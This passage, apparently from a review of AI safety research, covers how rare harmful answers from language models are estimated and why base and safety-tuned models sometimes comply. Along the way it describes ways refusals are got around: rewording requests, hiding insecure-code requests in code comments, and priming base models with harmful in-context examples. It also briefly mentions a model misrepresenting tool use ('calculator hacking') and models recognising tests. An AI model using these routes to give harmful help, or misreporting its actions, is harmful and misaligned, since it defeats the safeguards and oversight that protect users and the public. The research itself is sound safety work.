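The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, these largest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. If the scores behave this way and S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

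log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. They expect the worst of n prompts to have a score that only a fraction 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives that score, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

−log Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000. So even a sample in which every prompt looks safe can lead to a forecast of much higher risk at a larger scale.

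For the main test, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Measuring so many query risks by sampling would have taken a great deal of computation, so Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer. This takes a single run of the model per prompt and requires no judge, but it understates the query risk because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

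Jones and colleagues made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, so the remaining 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. This matters because an underestimate can make a model look safe when it isn't.

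The test covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues pooled the results and gave no separate figures for the base models, so the test doesn't show whether the forecast works equally well before and after safety tuning.

A smaller test came closer to measuring actual help. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest risk in the sample was used as the forecast. But the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts, and a key term can appear in an answer that is wrong or useless.

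Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the query risks of 7,725 reworded requests, then used the estimates for 30 percent of the requests to predict how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given risk. If F(τ) is the share of sampled prompts with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but unlike the Gumbel fit, this formula can't forecast risks higher than any in the sample.

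### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations with a new model instead of using prompts written for a test. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

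Williams and colleagues give the figures behind this for GPT-5.4. The table shows rates per 100,000 answers, along with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual rate | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

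The forecasts for help with wrongdoing were close, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8. These cases are the more useful test, since a developer mainly wants warning of changes. Williams and colleagues had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the actual rates.

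Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as web searches that returned different results. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using older conversations, the largest error was only about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the simulation but can't know in advance what users will ask.

Deployment simulation still uses plain sampling, so it has the same difficulty with rare events. OpenAI says the lowest rate it can estimate is about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high takes about 600,000 messages without a case. A developer could estimate lower rates by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but Williams and colleagues leave this for future work.

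The rates also describe all traffic, so they would rise if malicious requests became more common. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts and software that calls the models directly, so it would miss someone who used an automated program to extract harmful help.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

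### Models seen only through their outputs

Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues introduced in September 2026 for their random-token prompts, needs only prompts and answers. In one set of tests, the rare event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

RareTrap works towards the rare event in stages. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to these, accepting a change only if the answer is still at least as long as the shortest answer among the 100. This produces 900 new prompts whose answers are also in the longest 10%. Repeating the process gives prompts with answers in the longest 1%, then the longest 0.1%, until many of the answers pass 20,000 tokens. If this takes three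 rounds of selection and a third of the final answers qualify, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 1 in 3,000.

That is close to what Eshra and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort. They used 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would have found only one such answer on average. In four comparisons on open-weight models, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with plain sampling. But generating the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

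Eshra and colleagues didn't test RareTrap on harmful help, where it might work less well. The method needs a measure that shows which prompts are getting closer to the rare event. Answer length is one such measure, but most judges score every refusal as zero. If all 1,000 starting prompts lead to refusals, the method has no basis for choosing which 100 to keep.

### Comparing the methods

The methods answer different questions, and their smallest figures are not directly comparable:

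| Method | What stays fixed | What the evaluator needs | How far published tests went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | One prompt | The model's weights | Agreement with plain sampling down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Logit path extrapolation | One prompt | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | Ranking of requests by compliance in 100,000 answers |
| Extreme-value forecast | A prompt distribution | Token probabilities or many answers per prompt | Worst of 90,000 prompts |
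| Deployment simulation | A set of real conversations | User traffic | About 1 in 200,000 messages |
| RareTrap | A distribution of random-token prompts | Answers only | Estimates down to about 1 in 4,300 |

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a rewording of it. Methods that cover a distribution of prompts handle rewordings better, but only for prompts like those in the distribution. None of these methods would reliably account for a new jailbreak or the requests people make once a model gains a new tool.

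People who want harmful help respond to refusals by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or copying a prompt that worked for somebody else. The extreme-value forecast treats 90,000 attempts as independent draws, and a person who adapts may find a working prompt much sooner. Deployment simulation includes some users who adapt, but they adapted to the previous model. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to longer conversations with a simulated user, though they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before responding.

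A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Deployment simulations are harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of cases from traditional evaluations.

Judge errors affect some methods more than others. In plain sampling, false alarms can outnumber real harmful answers when the true rate is small, as in the JADES example. Logit path extrapolation is less sensitive, because it relies on mixed models that comply often enough for real cases to outnumber the false alarms. Importance sampling can be very sensitive. Suppose the target almost always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 2, while harmful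 answers have tiny weights. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful among 1,000 samples would add about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times a true risk of 1 in a million. An evaluator reporting a risk that small should have a person check the flagged answers with the largest weights.

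## Why base models help with some harmful requests and not others

Developers don't train base models to refuse, so one might expect a base model to help with any harmful request it knows enough to answer. But there is also an argument that it will rarely help:

1. A base model continues a text the way its training data would.
2. In that data, assistants often refuse harmful requests.
3. When a base model doesn't refuse, it follows instructions too poorly to be useful.

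All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion is wrong for prompts that look like a conversation with an assistant. In tests published in October 2026, four open base models answered between 27 and 48 percent of harmful requests in ways that counted as harmful.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it describes the training objective, but it doesn't determine which part of the training data matters. That data includes tutorials, police reports, crime novels and forum arguments, and a harmful question has a different likely continuation in each. The second premise applies only when the text looks like an exchange with an assistant. The third depends on how the person writes the prompt, and it is less true of recent base models than of older ones.

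### How often base models refuse

A 2024 experiment tested the common belief that models learn to refuse only during safety tuning. The researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They generated one answer to each instruction with greedy decoding and counted it as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the instructions, and their chat versions refused 90 percent.

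The researchers had to adapt the templates for some models. The Qwen base model could use the chat template of its tuned version, but Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed the labels. For LLaMA 1, they left out the usual opening sentence about a helpful assistant because it would have hinted too strongly at how to reply.

That hint had a large effect in a follow-up test on Pythia 12B, an older base model. Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant, and all of them when the prompt opened with a sentence describing the assistant's answers as helpful, detailed and polite. The sentence did not mention refusing, but polite assistants in the training data presumably refuse such requests more often than unnamed speakers do.

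The 48 percent is the share of instructions counted as refused when greedy decoding gives one answer to each, so it doesn't measure the probability of refusal. An instruction that the model would refuse in 60 percent of samples can count as a full refusal, and one that it would refuse in 40 percent can count as none. The phrase search also misses refusals with unusual wording, which are more common in base models.

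The base models did not necessarily help with the other 52 percent, since some of those answers repeated the instruction or made no sense. The experiment is good evidence that base models refuse, but it doesn't measure how often they give harmful help.

Other base models vary widely in how often they refuse. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeEvo* that Llama-3-8B refused 48 percent of one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35 percent and Mistral-7B 16 percent. Labunets (2026) reports in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the base version of OLMo-2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, refuses little, while its tuned versions refuse nearly everything.

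### Where the refusals come from

There are three main explanations for refusals in models that nobody trained to refuse.

The first is chatbot transcripts in the training data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have since posted huge numbers of its answers online, including refusals. A base model trained on later web pages will have many examples of an AI assistant declining a request in its training data.

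Developers may also have changed the data themselves. Google filtered Gemma 2's training text to remove unsafe material. Alibaba trained Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, partly on instruction data and on text that earlier Qwen models had written. Filtering can raise the refusal rate without adding any refusals to the data. Suppose the data contains 100 replies to harmful questions, of which 90 help and 10 refuse. If a filter removes 80 of the helpful replies, the share of refusals rises from 10 percent to 50 percent.

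The third explanation is that refusals were already common on the web. People often say so when they can't or won't answer a question, and sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are ordinary on forums and support pages.

LLaMA 1 is the best test of these explanations, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT existed and doesn't seem to have added assistant-style data. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions, so leaked transcripts can't explain all refusals, and the third explanation has to account for at least some. Pythia was also trained on text older than ChatGPT, and it refused 13 percent of the instructions. This supports the same conclusion, though nobody has explained why Pythia refused so much less than LLaMA 1.

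The wording of the refusals suggests that the other two explanations matter for newer models. The Qwen and Gemma base models often refused in the style of a chatbot. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and often claimed that it didn't understand the request or know how to do it. Removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1. This might mean that LLaMA 1 refuses through a different internal mechanism, or only that it is a weaker model whose answers are harder to steer.

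A refusal in which the model says it doesn't know the answer is also weak evidence that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, since people say they don't know about many harmless topics too. The distinction is much clearer in Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the 7-billion-parameter base version 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. It refused 56.3 percent of the harmful requests and 5.5 percent of the harmless ones.

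Olmo 3's training data is public, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from it with paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the model had many refusals to learn from. The contrast with OLMo-2 1B is consistent with newer training mixes producing more refusals, but Olmo 3 is also seven times larger.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), changes to the pretraining text cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9 percent to 1.0 percent. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant refuses. Developers can therefore deliberately train a base model to refuse, and outsiders often can't tell whether they did when the data isn't published.

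### How the first words change the answer

The refusal rate of a base model is an average over answers that begin very differently. If c is the opening of an answer and Q(x, c) is the probability of harmful assistance once the answer has begun that way, the query risk is

Q(x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · Q(x, c)

Wang, Dravid and colleagues measured the second factor by fixing the opening and letting Olmo 3 write the rest. They sampled eight answers to each request at temperature 0.6, and a separate model judged whether each answer refused and whether it was harmful:

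| How the answer begins | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay" after a paragraph break | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |
| An agreeable phrase | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

In a separate search on harmful requests, apologies and agreeable phrases were both among the model's most likely openings. If, to simplify, we assume that it used each half the time, the query risk would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 56.5, or about 28 percent, which happens to be close to the measured 27.3 percent. Much of the uncertainty about how a base model will answer a harmful request can come from the first few tokens, because the model tends to continue the kind of answer it has started.

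The two "Okay" rows differ only in the punctuation and spacing before the word, but their rates of harmful answers differ by a factor of about 200. This may be because "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic texts in the later part of Olmo 3's base training that show a model reasoning through a problem. When "Okay" follows a paragraph break, the model tends to write that kind of text. It restates the request, and in one example it writes that the question is serious and illegal before refusing. After a space, "Okay" works more like ordinary agreement.

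Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this explanation on mathematics problems. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token training mix, then repeated the later part of Olmo 3's base training on the edited mix. When they made the model begin its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited mix. This is strong evidence for the first premise, because the word's effect came entirely from the text that followed it in training.

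They didn't repeat the experiment with refusals, so the link between refusals and particular documents is less certain. After an apology, the model's internal activations moved closer to those that refusal documents produce, as one would expect if those documents taught it to refuse. The table may not apply to other models. On two Qwen3 base models, an apology and an agreeable phrase had similar effects to those in Olmo 3, but "Okay" after a paragraph break made refusals less common.

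The training data contains both refusals and compliant answers, and small details of the prompt affect which one the model produces. This is the main objection to inferring a low rate of harmful help from the first two premises.

### From not refusing to helping

The third premise is that an answer that doesn't refuse can be very likely or very unlikely to be harmful, depending on how the model came to give it. In the Olmo 3 test with nothing fixed, the judge counted 62 percent of non-refusals as harmful. When the answer began with "Okay" after a paragraph break, the judge counted 1 percent of them as harmful.

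Even the 27.3 percent figure probably overstates the rate of usable help, because the judge's label also covers answers that only start to comply or that repeat the harmful request. The judge also didn't check whether any instructions would work.

*TamperBench* (2026) gives the base version of Mistral-7B an average StrongREJECT score of 0.31 on harmful requests, compared with 0.64 for the official assistant version. The assistant version was more harmful because its developer had trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse much. Based on a reading of sampled answers, *TamperBench* attributes the base version's low score mostly to poor instruction-following. Yu and colleagues also found that the base version didn't reliably follow the instruction format, so they used the assistant version in their later experiments.

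The premise is weaker for other base models. On a second set of harmful requests, Yu and colleagues measured compliance rates of 48 percent for Llama-3-8B, 33 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 42 percent for Mistral-7B. In tests by Angell and colleagues, the safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of requests under greedy decoding. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap between the Llama models.

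Yu and colleagues then looked for a small group of internal units that could produce refusals without the rest. The group they found made up less than 1 percent of the units they searched. When they switched it off, the three models almost never refused, and their compliance rates rose to between 88 and 91 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect.

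If poor instruction-following had been the main obstacle, removing refusals should have led mostly to rambling and repeated questions. It didn't, which is evidence against the third premise. The evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the search also favoured groups whose removal made the rest of the model produce compliant answers, so it may have improved compliance as well as removing refusals.

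How often a base model gives harmful answers can also depend on which requests are tested. In another set of tests by Yu and colleagues, the Qwen base model gave harmful answers to 34 percent of the requests in one test set and 7.5 percent in a second. The Llama base model did so for 50 and 53 percent. The second set is older, widely copied and full of blunt requests, so Qwen's training data may have contained refusals of similar requests, but this is a guess.

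### Whether poor instruction-following protects against misuse

Some people have assumed that base models can't follow instructions, so publishing their weights gives little help to someone who wants to misuse them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested this with demonstrations, which are worked examples in the prompt that show the model what kind of answer should follow. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights.

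Researchers put 240 malicious questions to five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. Relevance means how far the answer did what the malicious user wanted, so a refusal gets a 1 for relevance.

Without demonstrations of harmful answers, the models' answers were mostly on topic but shallow. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 3.9 for relevance, 2.0 for depth and 2.2 for detail. With demonstrations, it scored 4.4, 3.9 and 3.5. The largest gains were therefore in the quality of the answers, where base models fall short according to the third premise. All five models had higher average scores than chat models finetuned on harmful data.

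The average scores can be misleading because a clear, accurate refusal scores high on clarity and accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that other researchers had designed to make base models act like well-behaved assistants. With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's relevance score fell from 3.6 to 1.2, but its average score rose from 3.1 to 3.3. Relevance, depth and detail are better guides to harm. The study used GPT-4 to judge accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the answers would have worked.

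That model continued whichever pattern the prompt had set up. With the same weights, its relevance score was 1.2 after examples of good behaviour, 3.6 with no examples and 4.2 after examples of harmful answers.

Poor instruction-following therefore offers some protection against a person who types a question and gives up after a bad answer, but little against someone willing to write a longer prompt, which takes far less skill and equipment than finetuning. The model's knowledge is the remaining limit. A small base model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject won't gain it from a few examples in the prompt.

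The protection is also getting weaker, because newer base models are trained on instructions and worked reasoning that make them better at answering questions. The same data often contains refusals, so a newer base model may refuse more requests but also give better answers to those it doesn't refuse. Evaluators have to measure which effect is larger for each model.

### Base and tuned models that write code

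A base model hardly needs to follow instructions to complete code, because an unfinished program is already a document to continue. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, four base and six instruction-tuned. Each model completed 700 small web programs that contained a comment asking for insecure code. Automated checks then flagged security weaknesses of at least medium severity.

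On average, the base models produced vulnerable code in 86.5 percent of cases and the tuned models in 84.5 percent. On ordinary programming tasks without such comments, individual models did so in 1.7 to 5.1 percent of cases. Those tasks also gave the models fewer chances to make a security mistake, so the comments don't account for the whole difference.

With only ten models, the gap of 2 percentage points between the groups is uncertain. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points, so the data rules out a gap of more than 10 points but not one of 5. Three pairs of models give a closer comparison, because both members of each pair share the same base training:

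| Model pair | Base | Tuned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

Tuning lowered the rate slightly in every pair. The base models easily did what the comment asked, a clear exception to the third premise.

The comments look like a programmer's notes and don't resemble the requests people usually refuse, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply with openly harmful requests. The tuned models also had fairly light safety training, so the result may not hold for the most heavily tuned commercial models. However, in one example from Munir and colleagues, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused to write a piece of insecure code when asked directly but wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program.

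## Why safety-tuned models still sometimes help

Safety tuning makes harmful answers rarer but almost never removes them. This is partly because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any answer has some chance of appearing unless the program discards unlikely tokens before it samples. That chance could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion. The mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback is more informative, because it shows that under idealised conditions this kind of tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a small but nonzero factor.

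### How tuning changes the odds

In this kind of training, the developer rewards good answers but usually also penalises the model for moving away from the model it started as. For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the derivation adds that condition with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

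r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

Now suppose that every harmless answer gets a reward of 1 and every harmful answer gets 0. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers and dividing by the total for harmless ones cancels Z and leaves

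odds of harm after tuning = odds of harm before tuning × exp(−1/β)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives an equivalent formula for any yes-or-no reward. On the log-odds scale, tuning subtracts 1/β.

If the starting model helps half the time and β is 0.109, then 1/β is about 9.2 and the odds fall by a factor of 10,000. The tuned model helps about 1 time in 10,000. The same tuning has different results for requests that the starting model treats differently:

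| Probability of harmful help before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 990,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 100 |

Training doesn't reduce the chance of harmful help to zero because the last reductions would raise the penalty more than the reward. In the 50 percent case, going from 1 in 10,000 to zero would raise the average reward by 0.0001 but the penalty by about 0.00011. A developer can reduce the risk further by weakening the penalty. With β at 0.05, the tuned model would help about 1 time in 485 million.

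### Where the formula is too simple

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that has already had supervised finetuning, not from the base model. For safety, that finetuning includes training on refusals. The factor of 10,000 therefore covers only the effect of reinforcement learning. If supervised finetuning had already cut a base model's rate from 50 to 5 percent, the final risk would be about 1 in 190,000. Working out a tuned model's risk from its base model's rate therefore requires knowing how much supervised finetuning changed that rate.

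Training also falls short of the best possible result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward a model could reach for a given KL divergence. On a safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with each of three common algorithms earned rewards well below that limit. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, but needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the largest divergences. Trained models may therefore give harmful answers more often than the formula predicts.

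Reward models also make mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives one kind of harmful answer 0.5 instead of 0. With β at 0.109, the odds of that kind of answer fall by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. If the reward model scores it above the harmless answers, tuning makes it more likely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from such errors grows exponentially as β shrinks. Weakening the penalty therefore removes the harmful answers that the reward model scores correctly but amplifies its errors on the rest. These errors probably matter more in practice than the penalty does, because a developer can lower β but can't list every answer the reward model will score wrongly.

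Some researchers want to drop the penalty when training models to reason. In theory, the best model would then give no harmful answers, but training ends after a limited number of steps, and the softmax still gives every answer some probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and treats the formula as only suggestive of what real training does. The formula is useful for explaining why the risk is small but not zero, but not for estimating its size.

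### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how often these small probabilities turn into harmful answers. It covered Llama-3.1-8B and four other safety-tuned models, with the same 313 requests for each:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
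| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy column, the four safest models gave harmful answers to only five, five, three and one requests, which is too few to compare them reliably. Sampling shows clear differences between them. When sampled, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 82 percent of the requests, although by the 3/n rule its chance of giving one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 for any of those requests.

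False alarms could inflate the second column. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never helped. But even if every harmful answer counted for Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would affect about 18 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, far below its 74 percent. The judge might misread one model's refusals more often than another's, but most of the Llama figure is probably real.

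The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples. With 100 samples on a subset of 100 requests, the shares were 11 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Qwen. With 10,000 samples on the full set, they were 74 percent for Llama and 64 percent for Qwen.

The model that gives harmful answers to more requests after a few samples can be the one that does so for fewer requests after many. This is because a few samples per request reveal only the requests with a fairly high query risk, while many samples also reveal those with a tiny one. Suppose model A has a query risk of 1 in 100 on a fifth of the requests and practically none on the rest, and model B has a query risk of 1 in 5,000 on every request. After 100 samples per request, A has given a harmful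 answer to about 13 percent of the requests and B to about 2 percent. After 10,000 samples, the figures are about 20 percent for A and 86 percent for B.

Model B's average risk is ten times lower, so it would give a tenth as many harmful answers if people made each request equally often. It looks far worse in the longer test, but it is the worse model only against someone willing to repeat a request thousands of times. Llama and Qwen seem to differ in a similar way, with more moderately risky requests for Qwen and more very slightly risky ones for Llama. Comparing their safety therefore requires specifying how many attempts a user will make.

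### Rewording the request

Asking again in different words can work much better than repeating the same words. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, the request whose risk for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent was about spreading hostility towards foreigners. Two other models reacted to paraphrases of it in a similar way:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases | Change in log-odds |
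|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1 million | 19% | +12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 8 million | 28% | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% | +8.3 |

Tuning lowered the log-odds by 9.2 in the worked example above, but for two of these models, a change of wording raised them by more than that.

The smallest of these estimates are hard to check, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues also drew 100 plain samples with the original wording and 100 with the paraphrase they estimated to be riskiest. With the paraphrase, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

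These figures describe the worst of 25 wordings, so they fit a person who keeps rephrasing better than one who asks once. Some of the change may also come from shifts in meaning as well as wording. For two of the three models, the riskiest paraphrase of the request about foreigners could pass as a sociologist's question about how such attitudes spread. The paraphrases mostly kept the meaning of the originals, but slightly more neutral phrasing may be what gets past a refusal.

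A single risky wording can also account for most of a request's average risk. If 1 wording in 26 has a risk of 19 percent and the others have almost none, the average is about 0.7 percent. A published risk of 1 in a million for one of the other wordings would then be thousands of times too low for the request as a whole.

### Whether some prompt can always bring out a behaviour

If wording matters this much, there might always be some prompt that makes a tuned model misbehave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this claim. The theorem requires stronger assumptions than the common summary of it, which is that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that training leaves with a positive probability.

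It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Tuning makes α small. A prompt then changes the balance between the parts according to how likely each part was to have written it:

odds of the bad part after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × (probability of the prompt under the bad part / probability under the good part)

Suppose tuning has lowered α, the bad part's weight in the model, to 1 in 10,000, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under the bad part as under the rest. Two such sentences bring the odds back to even, and a third makes them 100 to 1 in favor of the bad part.

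The theorem uses a score that runs from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. If the bad part's average score never rises above γ, a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most about

(1/d) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here d is the average amount each sentence adds to the log-odds of the bad part. If d is 4.6 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives about 3.3 sentences when α is 1 in 10,000 and 5.3 when α is 1 in 100 million, so making the bad part 10,000 times rarer adds only two sentences to the prompt.

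Any model can be split into two parts on paper, but the theorem also assumes that one fixed part behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. Some models don't meet this demanding assumption. For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 whatever the prompt contains. No prompt makes harmful answers more common, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model has no persistent bad part for a prompt to strengthen. Real models respond strongly to context, so they are probably closer to the theorem's picture than to this example, but how close is an open question.

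Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad part from the model, so they finetuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in. When they fed text from the copy to the original model, the original began expressing the same attitudes after about three sentences. The model's default safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence. The test supports the predicted mechanism for attitudes, but continuing a text in a nasty tone is easier than giving correct instructions for something dangerous. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, while harmful help usually needs many sentences to be useful.

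In the same experiment, the estimated value of d was about five times larger for the chat version of Llama 2 than for the untuned model. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

These results don't measure how much effort an attacker needs. The proof builds its prompts by sampling from the bad part, which nobody can do with a real model. Making a stand-in for that part required finetuning the weights, and someone who can do that already has a badly behaved model and doesn't need the prompt. The theorem doesn't show how to find a working prompt through a company's chat service or how long the search would take. It also covers only the model, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the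 good part, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. The theorem is good evidence against relying on tuning alone for a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that every tuned model is easy to misuse.

### Examples in the prompt

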